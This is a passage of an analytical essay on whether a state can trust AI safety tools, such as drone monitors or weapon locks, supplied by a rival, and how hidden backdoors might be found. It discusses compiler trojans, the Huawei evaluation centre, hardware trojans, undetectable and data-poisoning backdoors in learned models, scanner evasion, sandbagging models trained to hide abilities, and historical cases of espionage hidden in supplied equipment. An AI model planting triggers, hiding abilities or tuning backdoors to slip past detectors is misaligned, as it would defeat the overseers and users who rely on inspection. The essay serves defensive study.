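The recipient could avoid most exposure by running the tool entirely inside its own facilities and sending nothing back. This works well for a test suite, because the supplier would learn little more than that the recipient had accepted it. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations of secure environments that keep test data private during an evaluation, which could help if the supplier doesn't want to hand over its pictures.

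A monitor needs more attention after delivery. If the supplier set the smoke threshold using its own cameras and the recipient's cameras give a grainier picture, the monitor may classify ordinary haze as smoke and block one valid shot in five. The supplier's engineers might correct this in a few days if they have logs and pictures, but otherwise they can only guess. Operators who are tired of false alarms may switch the monitor off, possibly without the supplier finding out, and then neither state gets the safety it wanted.

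The recipient could do the tuning itself, but it would need adjustable settings, good documentation, probably the monitor's source code, and engineers who understand all of it. A state with such engineers may be nearly able to write its own monitor, while states that lack them need the supplier's help most and would have to reveal the most to get it.

The recipient could compromise between sending everything and sending nothing. It could film haze over a civilian airfield with a similar commercial camera, check that the monitor makes the same mistake, and send the supplier that film. This wouldn't work for a fault that appears only with a secret sensor. For warhead inspections, engineers have designed information barriers, which measure a secret object but show the inspector only an agreed result. A similar barrier for a drone might report only the share of blocked shots that the recipient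 later judged valid. If that share were 20%, the supplier would know that the monitor was too cautious, but not that haze was the cause.

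## How far a hidden function can be found

A recipient that runs the drone monitor entirely on its own premises reveals little, but it still has to decide whether the monitor contains a hidden function. The obvious way to find out is to inspect the monitor's parts. Programmers write its source code, and a program called a compiler turns that code into instructions for a processor. Some of the monitor's judgements, such as whether a picture resembles the ones in the tests, would probably come from a learned model. The supplier could hide a function in the source code, the compiled program, the processor or the model, and inspectors need different methods for each.

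### Source code and deliberate mistakes

Governments that distrust a foreign program often ask to read its source code, as Russia did with Oracle's. A careful reader will usually find a crude backdoor, such as a secret password written into the program. A deliberate mistake is harder to find because programmers make so many accidental ones.

In 2003 somebody inserted two lines into a copy of the Linux operating system's source code. The lines appeared to check whether a user had administrator's rights, but they granted those rights because they used one equals sign instead of two, a common programming mistake. The Linux developers caught the change because their main copy had no record of its approval, and only then worked out what it did.

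In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers write short programs that look innocent but misbehave on purpose. NTI helped to set the 2015 task, which was to compare a radiation scan of a warhead with a reference scan in a way that let a cheating host fake a match. Linus Åkesson won with a program in which two parts used different byte sizes for the same numbers. The program was short enough to read in one sitting, so reading all of a small monitor's code doesn't guarantee that it is safe.

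Making a backdoor look like a mistake helps to hide it. But a reviewer who finds the flaw can repair it without deciding whether it was deliberate. Once the flaw is found, the disguise protects only the supplier, which can claim it was careless.

### Thompson's compiler

Reviewers could read every line of the monitor's source code and still miss a backdoor, because the drone runs the instructions that a compiler produced from that code. In his 1984 prize lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how a compiler could add a backdoor that appears in neither the program's source code nor the compiler's. He suggested that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote a program than any statement that it is clean.

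His argument depends on the fact that a compiler is itself a program, and that people normally use the old version to compile the new one:

1. Someone changes the compiler so that it adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. The password program's source stays clean, but the change is visible in the compiler's source.
2. The same person makes a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a new compiler, it adds both changes to the result.
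3. After compiling this version once, the person deletes both changes from the compiler's source.

All the source code is now clean, but the compiler binary still contains both changes and passes them on to later versions compiled with it. Thompson concluded, as quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015), "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

Thompson actually planted a backdoor in a compiler inside his own company. According to *Trusting Trust*, a set of notes on the lecture, a bug in the backdoor made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. A colleague noticed the growth and rebuilt the compiler from lower-level code, which removed the backdoor by accident.

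One answer is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. The recipient can then compile the monitor and compare the result with the file the supplier shipped. This catches a supplier that showed inspectors one program and delivered another. It doesn't catch Thompson's trick if both sides use the same corrupted compiler, because both will get the same corrupted file.

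David Wheeler worked out a fuller answer in a 2009 dissertation. The inspector compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler from an unrelated maker. The result should do the same job as the suspect compiler, though it won't match it bit for bit because the second compiler arranges instructions differently. The inspector then uses this result to compile the same source code again. The output should be identical to what the suspect compiler produces when it compiles its own source. If it isn't, either someone has tampered with the compiler or the build isn't reproducible.

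The second compiler can be slow and old, and may even have backdoors of its own, as long as it doesn't have the same one as the first. Another approach is to build everything up from a program small enough to check by hand. In 2023 the developers of Guix, a free operating system, did this starting from a program of 357 bytes.

A state can handle Thompson's problem more easily than his moral suggests. If the recipient gets the monitor's source code and compiles it with a compiler its rival never touched, a trojan in the supplier's compiler can't get into the monitor. The recipient needs to compare files only if it installs the supplier's compiled version.

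### The British centre that examined Huawei's code

British telecoms companies installed software already compiled by its supplier, the Chinese company Huawei. In November 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an arrangement with the British government. Huawei owned and funded the centre, and British officials decided what it examined. Its staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. From 2014 an Oversight Board reported on the centre's work every year. A senior British cyber-security official chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

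The evaluation centre was difficult to staff. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2016* records 359 applications in nine months of 2015, which led to 12 offers. The centre then had 30 people, and it never had many more than 40. In 2015 they tested ten products in isolation and four in copies of a customer's network. Ordinary scanning software was enough to find some of the flaws.

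The centre could read Huawei's source code from the start, but it struggled to show that this was the code running in British networks. It first tried in 2011 and failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the parts of the code that British customers had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered everything again the following year. Every new package contained more code than the old one, according to the Oversight Board's 2018 report. So for about six years, a hidden function could have been in code that the inspectors had not received.

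| Year examined | Matching source code to installed software | The board's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Early work looked promising | Confident in the centre's assurance |
| 2016 | Partial source code, and builds that could not be repeated | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2017 | One of four trial products built repeatably | Limited assurance only |
| 2018 | No operator able to use that build, and checks on the others unfinished | Limited assurance, with no material progress |
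| 2019 | Eight builds matched | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | Eight builds matched | No overall improvement in quality |

The board's verdict for 2016, in *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), looks generous given what the centre already knew about the missing code.

The board's *Annual Report 2019* explains why matching was hard. Some of Huawei's tools produced different output from the same source, and the computers that assembled the software still held leftovers from earlier jobs. Components with the same version number differed significantly. The centre examined 39 products in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. The report also notes that a match does not show whether the code is secure.

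By the end of 2019, eight years after its first attempt, the centre had matched eight builds. The board's *Annual Report 2020* calls this a bespoke project, because Huawei's normal process still didn't produce matching builds. Four British operators were also running five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each separately.

British officials thought poor engineering, rather than the Chinese state, had caused the defects. An episode from 2019 shows how hard it is to judge intent from code alone. The centre found critical flaws in equipment that customers could reach directly. While fixing them, Huawei added a command that switched off the product's protective checks. That change would have helped a saboteur, but the officials attributed it to Huawei's poor process for fixing flaws.

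Some concealment may have been deliberate without being espionage. The officials suspected that certain developers were hiding bad code instead of improving it, and Dark Reading's *UK Watchdog Criticizes Huawei for Lax Software Security, Development* (2019) reported that Huawei suppressed warnings from security tools. Suppressing a warning to meet a deadline leaves much the same trace as suppressing it to protect a backdoor.

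Gilmore (2020), in *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*, objected that the centre was finding problems typical of the whole industry. This is reasonable, because Britain had no such centre for Huawei's competitors and so no good baseline. But it doesn't help a recipient much, because if ordinary commercial code contains hundreds of flaws, a supplier can hide a deliberate one among them.

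The Strategist, an Australian commentary site, observed that the board grew less confident as the centre became more capable. This is to be expected if the early confidence was based on a superficial search. The board's *Annual Report 2021* notes that Huawei fixed every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020, yet the centre kept finding new ones. According to City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, the government then stopped publishing the reports, although the centre continued its work.

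A drone monitor would be easier to inspect than Huawei's equipment, because its code would be far smaller than the software of a national phone network and the recipient could compile it at home. But Huawei had a large market to protect and mostly cooperated, and it still took seven years to hand over all the code.

### Hardware

Thompson expected backdoors to be harder to detect at lower levels of a machine. A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker and three colleagues showed how to weaken the random-number generator in an Intel design by changing only the chemical treatment of some transistors. The wiring stayed the same, so an ordinary microscope would show nothing unusual. The weakened generator would also still pass its self-test.

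Inspectors have had some success since then. Puschner and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, ground down four chips, photographed them with an electron microscope and compared the images with design files containing 40 deliberate alterations, of which they found 37. The three they missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features of the four. Today's most advanced chips are much denser. Their software raised about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million circuit cells, few enough for people to check.

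This method destroys the chip, so inspectors can only test a sample and infer from it what the chips in the drones contain. The supplier must not be able to choose that sample. The method also needs a trustworthy design to compare the chip with, because if the supplier put the trojan in the design, the chip will match it.

In May 2020 new American sanctions cut Huawei off from chips designed or made with American technology. The NCSC, the British agency that directed the Banbury centre's work, concluded that Huawei might have to create its own chip-design tools in a hurry. The centre would then have to examine the tools as well as the equipment, since a design tool stands between the engineer and the chip much as a compiler stands between the programmer and the program. The inspectors had not found a Chinese backdoor, but the agency thought that gaining confidence in equipment built with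 the new chips would be extremely hard and perhaps impossible. In July the government decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027.

A recipient can avoid most of the hardware problem by accepting the monitor only as software and running it on a processor it already trusts, though a recipient that buys its chips abroad may not have such a processor.

### Backdoors in learned models

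A learned model's behaviour comes from millions or billions of weights rather than source code in the usual sense, and nobody wrote any of those weights to do a particular job. If the supplier trained the part of the monitor that recognises unfamiliar conditions, the recipient could have every weight and still not know how the model will respond to a certain pattern on a ship's hull.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that a model can contain a backdoor that no feasible computation can detect, even by comparing the model with an untampered one. Someone with the secret key can change the model's answer to any input by altering that input slightly.

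The more general of their two main results concerns an inspector who can only give the model inputs and look at its answers. Whoever trains the model adds a hidden check for a digital signature concealed in fine details of the input. Only the holder of the key can produce a valid signature, so finding even one input on which the tampered and honest models disagree would amount to forging a signature. The proof works for any classifier if secure digital signatures exist, as most cryptographers believe. An inspector who can read the model's internals might still notice the signature check.

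The other result applies even when inspectors can see everything, including the weights and the training data, but only for certain simple networks. In one kind, the first layer consists of random numbers, and training adjusts only what comes after. Someone planting a backdoor can draw those numbers from a distribution that looks properly random but has a secret direction in it. To detect this, an inspector would have to solve a problem related to lattices (grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers also believe is infeasible to solve. The proof does not cover the deep networks in a modern drone or language model.

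The theorems therefore rule out a detector that works against every possible backdoor, but a detector can still be good at finding the backdoors that people actually plant. The second construction also requires the cheat to choose the random numbers used in training. If the recipient chooses them and repeats the training, that backdoor disappears. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, a 2024 paper by Goldwasser and other colleagues, showed that for some simple kinds of task a user can remove a backdoor's effect without finding it.

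### The 250 poisoned documents

A supplier that trains a model controls everything about it. An outsider who can only slip material into the training data has less power, but apparently needs very little material. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute that Fedasiuk cites. The researchers trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included documents in which nonsense followed a short trigger phrase.

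Poisoning a model with 100 documents did not work reliably, but 250 documents worked at every model size tested. The largest model was no harder to poison than the smallest, even though it was trained on over twenty times as much clean text and the 250 documents made up only about 0.00016% of its training text. Many people had assumed that an attacker would have to corrupt a fixed share of the data, which would make large models safer.

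The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish when given the phrase. The researchers chose this behaviour because it is easy to measure, and they left open whether larger models or more complicated behaviour would need more documents. Even this backdoor would be a serious problem if the monitor depended on the model.

The result means that a recipient that trains its own model also has to know where its data came from. It should also check the files that accompany the model. Fedasiuk describes a method, which the company Pillar Security disclosed in July 2025, of hiding instructions in a widely used type of model file, where most users and security tools would not see them. Because these instructions are text, they are much easier to inspect than weights once somebody knows to look.

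### What detectors can find

One established way to find a trigger in an image model is to use a program to search for the smallest change that makes the model give the same answer to almost any picture. If a tiny patch makes the model label trucks, tents and trees as a "civilian bus", someone probably put that shortcut there. The search works best when the trigger is small and fixed, so a supplier could make it less effective by choosing a large trigger that varies between pictures.

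*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Microsoft researchers, reports one of the best results for finding backdoors in language models. Poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so the scanner extracts fragments of these examples, assembles possible triggers, and checks whether they disturb the model's internal activity in a characteristic way. It identified 36 of 41 models that had been trained to give a fixed response to a trigger, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. It needs the model's weights, and it does less well when the backdoor's output varies.

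A scanner that missed five of 41 backdoors would be good enough for a company screening downloads, but not for an air force. Researchers had planted those backdoors by known methods, whereas a hostile supplier could run the published scanner on its own model and keep changing the backdoor until the scanner missed it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. A recipient that wants a serious inspection should therefore insist on getting the training data, which the supplier may not want to hand over.

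The UK institute got a more discouraging result in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team trained some models to hide their abilities under certain conditions, and another team could not reliably tell these from honest models. Methods that looked inside the models showed promise but raised false alarms. Further training on correct answers did reveal the hidden abilities. Fedasiuk concludes that no certification can guarantee that even a medium-sized model has no backdoor, and the detection results do not contradict this.

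### AI as an inspector

The Banbury centre was always short of people, but AI has since removed much of that limit for ordinary code. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 software flaws were disclosed between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025, and that the security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI.

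AI can also reconstruct source code from a compiled program. 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026) describes hobbyists who use it to do this for commercial games, which used to take teams of volunteers years. AI agents are good at this because they can automatically compile their reconstruction and compare it with the original, as TechSpot explained in *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026).

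This is the Banbury centre's matching problem in reverse, and it weakens Thompson's argument. A recipient that has only the compiled monitor could get a readable reconstruction of its source code, and could prove with a clean compiler that this code produces the program on the drone. If a corrupted compiler had added a backdoor, an inspector could read it in the reconstruction, though it might still look like a mistake.

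For code, AI seems to favour the inspector over the supplier. The supplier can test a backdoor against the same AI before delivery, but cannot improve the backdoor after handing over the monitor. The recipient can inspect that copy again with every new AI model for as long as the drone is in service, and also gains from every accidental flaw it repairs.

The recipient's advantage shrinks if the supplier's AI is several months ahead, because a backdoor that the stronger AI can't find will probably get past the weaker one too. The recipient could catch up later, but a war might start before then, and the recipient would have to catch up again after each update from the supplier. It also can't simply use its rival's best model for the inspection, because that model might have a backdoor too.

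AI has helped less with inspecting learned models than with inspecting ordinary programs, whose source code it can help rebuild. A learned model was never written as source code, so there is none to rebuild.

### What a clean inspection proves

If good reviewers and good AI find nothing in the monitor's source code, the recipient can be fairly sure that the code has no crude backdoor, but can't rule out a subtle flaw, whether planted or accidental. A machine-checked proof could give more assurance, but only about properties that somebody thought to state.

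If the compiler is sound, a matching build proves that the code on the drone was built from the reviewed source code. It is reasonable to trust the compiler if it passes Wheeler's test or is the recipient's own. A clean hardware inspection means that the sampled chips match their design, as far as the microscope can show. A clean scan of a learned model proves the least, because it shows only that the model probably doesn't have the kinds of backdoor that the scanner's makers had thought of. A cautious recipient would train its own model for the monitor or use simple written rules instead, even if they worked somewhat less well.

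None of these inspections would catch a test suite that leaves out the camouflage netting, because its code could be flawless.

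## Whether fear of discovery restrains the supplier

An inspection that misses some backdoors can still discourage a supplier from planting one. When the supplier delivers the drone monitor, it can't be sure what the recipient's engineers will find this year, or in ten years with better tools. If they find a backdoor, the recipient will probably remove the monitor and end the cooperation. The recipient's drones will then be more likely to attack something by mistake, which is what the supplier wanted to prevent. The recipient will also distrust the supplier's later offers, including honest ones. A rational supplier would therefore not plant a backdoor.

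The history of PALs gives some support to the point about later offers. RAND argues that this history shows a track record of contact between experts can be critical to cooperation years later. A supplier whose backdoor was discovered would lose the benefit of that record.

### When planting a backdoor pays

Suppose the supplier can ship either an honest monitor or the same monitor with a backdoor. Its choice depends on four quantities:

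- *p* is the probability that the recipient finds the backdoor before the supplier uses it.
- *V* is the backdoor's value to the supplier if nobody finds it.
- *S* is the safety benefit that the supplier loses if the recipient throws the monitor out.
- *R* is the wider cost of discovery, such as retaliation and the distrust of other governments.

An honest monitor already gives the supplier S. A backdoor that stays hidden keeps S and adds V, while a backdoor that the recipient finds loses S and costs R as well. Compared with honesty, then, the supplier gains V with probability 1 − p and loses S + R with probability p. Planting pays when

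(1 − p)V > p(S + R)

which is the same as saying that p is below a threshold, p* = V / (V + S + R).

With the illustrative values V = 10, S = 5 and R = 15, the threshold is 10/30, or one third. The supplier should not insert a backdoor if it thinks the recipient has more than a one-in-three chance of finding it. An audit that caught only 40% of backdoors would therefore be enough to deter the supplier.

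### What a clean audit tells the recipient

The recipient doesn't know what values the supplier has in mind. Suppose, again for illustration, that it initially sees a 20% chance that the monitor has a backdoor, and that its audit catches 60% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 such monitors, 20 would have backdoors. The audit would catch 12 of those and pass the other eight, along with the 80 without backdoors. Eight of the 88 monitors that passed would therefore have a backdoor, so a clean audit should lower the recipient's estimate from 20% to about 9%.

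A company choosing office software might accept a 9% risk of a backdoor. But suppose the tool is a lock for the recipient's nuclear weapons, and a backdoor would let the supplier disable them all. Say the recipient values the lock's safety benefit at 1 and the loss of its deterrent at 50, a figure that already allows for the chance that war never comes. A 9% risk of losing 50 is an expected loss of about 4.5, several times the benefit. The recipient should refuse the lock unless it thinks the chance of a backdoor is below 2%. If it starts with a suspicion of 20%, a clean audit would lower that enough only if the audit catches at least about 92% of backdoors.

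A second audit with the same success rate would lower the suspicion to about 4%, but only if it were independent of the first. A second team using the same methods would miss most of the backdoors that the first team missed.

The two calculations are compatible because the recipient doesn't know how much the supplier values the backdoor. If the supplier values it at 10, its threshold is one third, so an audit that catches 60% of backdoors will deter it and the recipient has nothing to suspect. But if the supplier secretly values the backdoor at 60, its threshold is 75% and the same audit won't deter it. The recipient's 20% is in effect a guess at how likely it is to be dealing with a supplier of the second kind.

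Governments have hidden intelligence equipment or intelligence work inside useful things before, and in three well-documented cases the fear of discovery didn't stop them.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In *The intelligence coup of the century*, Miller (2020) used a classified CIA history and a parallel German account to show that the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, had secretly controlled the company from 1970. By then, the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking service, had designed the internal workings of one of Crypto's machines. An NSA analyst had realised that an electronic machine could seem to produce random characters while repeating itself often enough for experts to crack the pattern. The rigged designs sometimes cut the time needed to break a message from months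 to seconds.

The two agencies gained a great deal of intelligence. At times in the 1980s, Crypto machines accounted for roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. During Iran's war with Iraq, American agencies intercepted more than 19,000 Iranian messages sent through the machines and could read 80 to 90% of Iran's traffic. The customers also paid for the machines, so the operation made a profit for years.

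The full story came out only in 2020, two years after the CIA had sold off Crypto AG, but customers had suspected something long before. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Buehler, who knew nothing about the CIA's role, and held him for nine months. The company paid $1 million for his release, and the BND secretly supplied the money. Buehler then took his suspicions to the Swiss press. At least half a dozen countries, including Argentina, Italy and Saudi Arabia, cancelled or suspended their contracts. Iran, however, went back to buying Crypto machines almost immediately.

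The affair frightened one of the two owners, the BND, which feared outrage in Europe if its part became known. In 1993 it sold its share to the CIA for $17 million, and the CIA carried on for another 25 years. Both agencies had lived through the same scandal and probably thought discovery about equally likely, but Germany had more to lose among its neighbours, so R in the model was higher for Germany than for the United States.

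A state that offers a safety tool to its rival can't hide its role behind a neutral Swiss company. The Soviet Union and China, the governments with the most to fear, suspected Crypto's ties to the West and protected themselves by never buying from it. The CIA's historians also had reason to present the operation as a triumph. Even so, Miller's account makes it hard to believe that fear of discovery reliably keeps a supplier honest.

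### UN weapons inspections in Iraq

In Iraq, the recipient knew that the equipment was foreign. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It depended on staff and equipment lent by governments, above all the United States.

In 1996 American technicians installed equipment that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites to its headquarters in Baghdad. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarises a Washington Post investigation which found that the technicians had also hidden antennas in the equipment to intercept microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units. UNSCOM's leaders said they knew nothing about this. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, the technicians were intelligence operatives and the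 spying lasted three years. A White House spokesman confirmed that the United States had gathered intelligence in support of UNSCOM, but wouldn't say whether it had done so without UNSCOM's knowledge.

A separate operation began with UNSCOM's approval in 1996, when inspectors started carrying radio scanners to learn how Iraq's security forces were hiding weapons. Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* reproduces a Washington Post report that the United States took over the operation in March 1998, replaced the scanners with automatic equipment and sent the recordings to the NSA. The NSA gave UNSCOM's two top officials the parts it considered relevant and kept the rest. UNSCOM couldn't tell whether it was getting everything it needed, and its officials became so suspicious that Washington let them visit the NSA to look at the raw material. An inspection of the original scanners would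 have found nothing wrong, because the problem began when the United States replaced them.

It isn't clear how much the United States gained. American officials told the Post that the material Washington kept had been of "scant value" against Saddam Hussein's government. They had reason to understate its value, because they were defending themselves against a charge of misusing the inspections. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* cites other reports that the information helped Washington choose targets for air strikes in December 1998.

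Newspapers revealed both operations in early 1999, after about three years. Vest and Madsen (1999) wrote that the revelations finally killed UNSCOM. The dates don't fit this well, because Iraq had banned inspections in August 1998 and all monitoring in October, and the inspectors left just before the December strikes. Rolf Ekéus, who had led UNSCOM until 1997, blamed its failure solely on political problems in the Security Council, according to the British Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*. But Ekéus had approved the radio scanners, so he is not a neutral witness either.

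The spying probably did more to delay the inspectors' return than to cause their departure. Arms Control Association's *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament* reports that Iraq refused to cooperate with UNMOVIC, the UN's new inspectorate, because it saw UNMOVIC as a repackaged version of the old one. Iraq was also angry about the bombing and wanted an end to sanctions, and nobody can say how much each grievance mattered. Inspectors did not return until 2002. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* reports that Iraq worked on banned missiles in the meantime, which suggests that the United States lost some of the safety that the inspections had given it.

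The governments that lent equipment to UNSCOM faced little risk of an audit, because UNSCOM needed their help and had few means of checking what they supplied. After UNSCOM had closed, UNMOVIC concluded that an inspection agency must be completely independent and be seen to be so. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) recommended protecting the exchange of information between inspectors and intelligence agencies against misuse by the governments that supply it, as well as by the government under inspection.

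### The vaccination campaign in Pakistan

In 2011 the CIA suspected Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in the Pakistani town of Abbottabad. It recruited a Pakistani doctor to run a vaccination campaign in the area, hoping to get DNA from children in the compound and confirm they were bin Laden's relatives. The doctor apparently never got the samples. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and the Pakistani public learned about the ruse in July. The ruse had stayed secret for only months, and the CIA seems to have gained little from it.

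The damage was much greater. The Taliban used the news in a propaganda campaign against vaccines and the people who gave them. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) compared children born before and after the disclosure, in districts with more and less support for Islamist parties. It found that vaccination rates declined by between 23% and 39% in the areas where these parties had most support, relative to areas where they had less (Medical News Today, *How a covert CIA operation led to vaccine hesitancy in Pakistan*).

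The study is the best evidence that discovering one abuse can discredit honest offers, because ordinary vaccines were as safe after July 2011 as before. It also suggests that the effect depends on people wanting to exploit the news. A rival's government would probably have plenty of such people, including the officers who had opposed the foreign tool from the beginning.

Pakistani children suffered most of the harm when the CIA was found to have used a vaccination programme as cover. The agency's planners could ignore that harm unless somebody in Washington made them consider it. In 2014, after deans of American public health schools had protested, the White House said that the CIA would no longer use vaccination programmes as cover. Discovery did restrain the agency, but only after the children had been harmed.

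### Why a supplier might take the risk

A supplier may expect to pass off a backdoor as a mistake, as Crypto's secret owners did. According to the German account that Miller obtained, a rigged design had to pass the usual statistical tests and, if somebody found the flaw, be "easily masked as implementation or human errors." (Cryptographers had similar suspicions about Dual EC, an American random-number standard, years before they had good evidence.)

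Crypto used this kind of excuse on Argentina. In 1982, after losing the Falklands War, Argentina became convinced that its Crypto machines had let the British read its messages. The company sent Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician who was secretly working with the CIA. He told the Argentines that the NSA had probably cracked an outdated speech scrambler but that their main machine was still unbreakable, and they kept buying from Crypto.

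In the illustrative model, the supplier loses 20 if a backdoor is discovered. If it expects to explain away three out of four discoveries, its expected loss from a discovery falls to 5, and the chance of detection needed to deter it rises from one third to two thirds. An audit with a 60% chance of finding the backdoor would then no longer deter it. However, a recipient would probably give a rival less benefit of the doubt than Argentina gave a Swiss company.

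The recipient may also discover the backdoor only after the supplier has gained V, whereas the simple model assumes that any discovery comes in time to prevent this. In that case, planting the backdoor leaves the supplier better off whenever V is greater than p(S + R). With the same numbers, this holds whenever p is below one half. If V were more than 20, it would hold even if discovery were certain. The eavesdropping in Iraq was closer to this case, since the United States collected three years of transmissions before any newspaper reported it.

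This objection is stronger for spying than for a kill switch, because a kill switch has to stay hidden until the war starts. If the recipient has an independent 10% chance of finding the switch in each year of inspection, it has a 65% chance of finding it within ten years. A supplier that left out a kill switch for this reason might still use the monitor to spy.

A supplier that expects to fight next year has little use for another decade of safe drones or for its rival's trust, so S and R shrink while V grows. If V rises to 30 and S and R together fall to 10, the threshold is 75%. It may be too late to offer a new tool, because the recipient can see the war coming too, but the supplier could still use an update to add a backdoor to a monitor it delivered honestly years before. The recipient should therefore be most suspicious of updates that arrive during a crisis, even from a supplier with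 a long record of honesty. Refusing them is also risky, because a crisis is when the recipient most needs its drones not to fire by mistake.

All these calculations treat the supplier as one decision-maker, but the agency that plants a backdoor may not suffer if it is discovered. An intelligence service gets credit for the intercepted messages, while discovery loses the diplomats their agreement and leaves the armed forces facing a rival whose weapons are less safe. An agency that ignored S and R would plant a backdoor whenever it had any chance of success.

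A government can reduce this problem by making political leaders approve such operations. This control worked as it should in the German account, in which senior intelligence officials complained that political leaders had ended one of the BND's most successful programmes. But a recipient can't see whether its rival has such rules or whether anyone obeys them. The officials who offer the monitor may sincerely promise that it has no backdoor because nobody has told them otherwise, just as Crypto's salesmen believed their machines were secure.

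### If nobody looks

If the recipient becomes convinced that fear of discovery will deter the supplier from planting a backdoor, it may stop inspecting. Discovery then becomes less likely, and the supplier again has an incentive to plant a backdoor.

The flaws in Crypto's machines weren't especially well hidden from a skilled engineer. Two of the company's own staff concluded that they could break one machine's code by comparing 100 encrypted characters with the original message. Another engineer, Peter Frutiger, went to Damascus to deal with Syrian complaints and apparently fixed the weaknesses himself. The NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages, and Crypto's chief executive fired Frutiger. Many governments kept using the machines into this century because they never got around to replacing them.

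The recipient can deter the supplier by inspecting only some versions. In the illustrative example, an audit that catches 60% of backdoors would have to cover at least five out of every nine versions to keep the chance of discovery at one third. The recipient would need to choose the versions at random and keep its choice secret, or the supplier would plant the backdoor in a version that wouldn't be checked.

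Outsiders could help search for backdoors. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals develop verification tools in the open and pay large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. This would make discovery more likely and harder for the supplier to suppress. The approach would work less well for a monitor whose code contains military secrets.

### The supplier's own interest in control

The best reason to expect restraint may be that the supplier wants its rival to keep control of its own weapons. If the tool is a lock that could prevent an unauthorised nuclear launch at one of the supplier's cities, S might be 100 rather than 5. With V still at 10 and R at 15, the threshold falls to 8%, so even a poor audit should deter the supplier.

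While it was in place, a backdoor meant to give the supplier control over the rival's arsenal could also make that arsenal harder to control and more dangerous. Somebody else might find the backdoor and use it. If the rival's generals discovered during a crisis that an enemy could disable their missiles, they might remove the locks, give local commanders the power to launch, or fire while they still could.

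V is much smaller than it first appears, because the supplier could never test the switch on the real arsenal. If the switch were certain to disable all the rival's nuclear weapons, V would be enormous too, since the supplier would have little left to fear from them. But if it worked on nine missiles out of ten, the tenth could still destroy a city. No sensible leader would start a war relying on such a switch, though a leader who already expected a nuclear attack might be glad to have it.

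Fear of discovery restrains the supplier less when the monitor is for armed drones. One mistaken drone attack is unlikely to destroy a city, so the supplier loses less if the recipient removes the monitor. The supplier could also tolerate misjudging how well a hidden switch would work, because a switch that failed on one drone in ten could still decide a battle.

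## Pakistan and American weapon locks after 2001

In the autumn of 2001 the United States had good reason to want Pakistan's nuclear weapons under firm control. It was about to attack the Taliban in neighbouring Afghanistan. Two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden there that August and talked about bomb design, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (2016). A coded lock might keep a terrorist from detonating a stolen warhead.

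Pakistan's leaders also worried that the United States might bomb their nuclear sites if they refused to help against the Taliban, and President Pervez Musharraf reportedly moved the weapons to at least six new secret locations. He later named protecting the arsenal as one reason he sided with Washington.

The United States decided, for its own reasons, not to share its weapon locks with Pakistan. Pakistan did distrust American locks, but the common account that it turned down an American offer for fear of a kill switch is wrong.

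### What Washington decided

The main public account is a New York Times article by David Sanger and William Broad from November 2007. Lewis (2007), in *No PALs For Paks*, quotes its passages on locks and thinks they show conclusively that Pakistan never received permissive action links (PALs). American officials debated sharing security techniques with Pakistan at least twice, just after its first nuclear tests in 1998 and after the attacks of September 2001. The second time, the Bush administration concluded that it could not legally share PALs.

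Many of the American government's nuclear experts had wanted to share permissive action links (PALs) with Pakistan because they considered its arsenal among the world's most vulnerable to terrorists. Officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that a transfer would violate both the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and American law. Some in the administration also feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons from a PAL. The same worry had kept the Clinton administration from sharing the locks with China. Sanger and Broad mention a further obstacle, Pakistan's suspicion that the locks would contain a kill switch.

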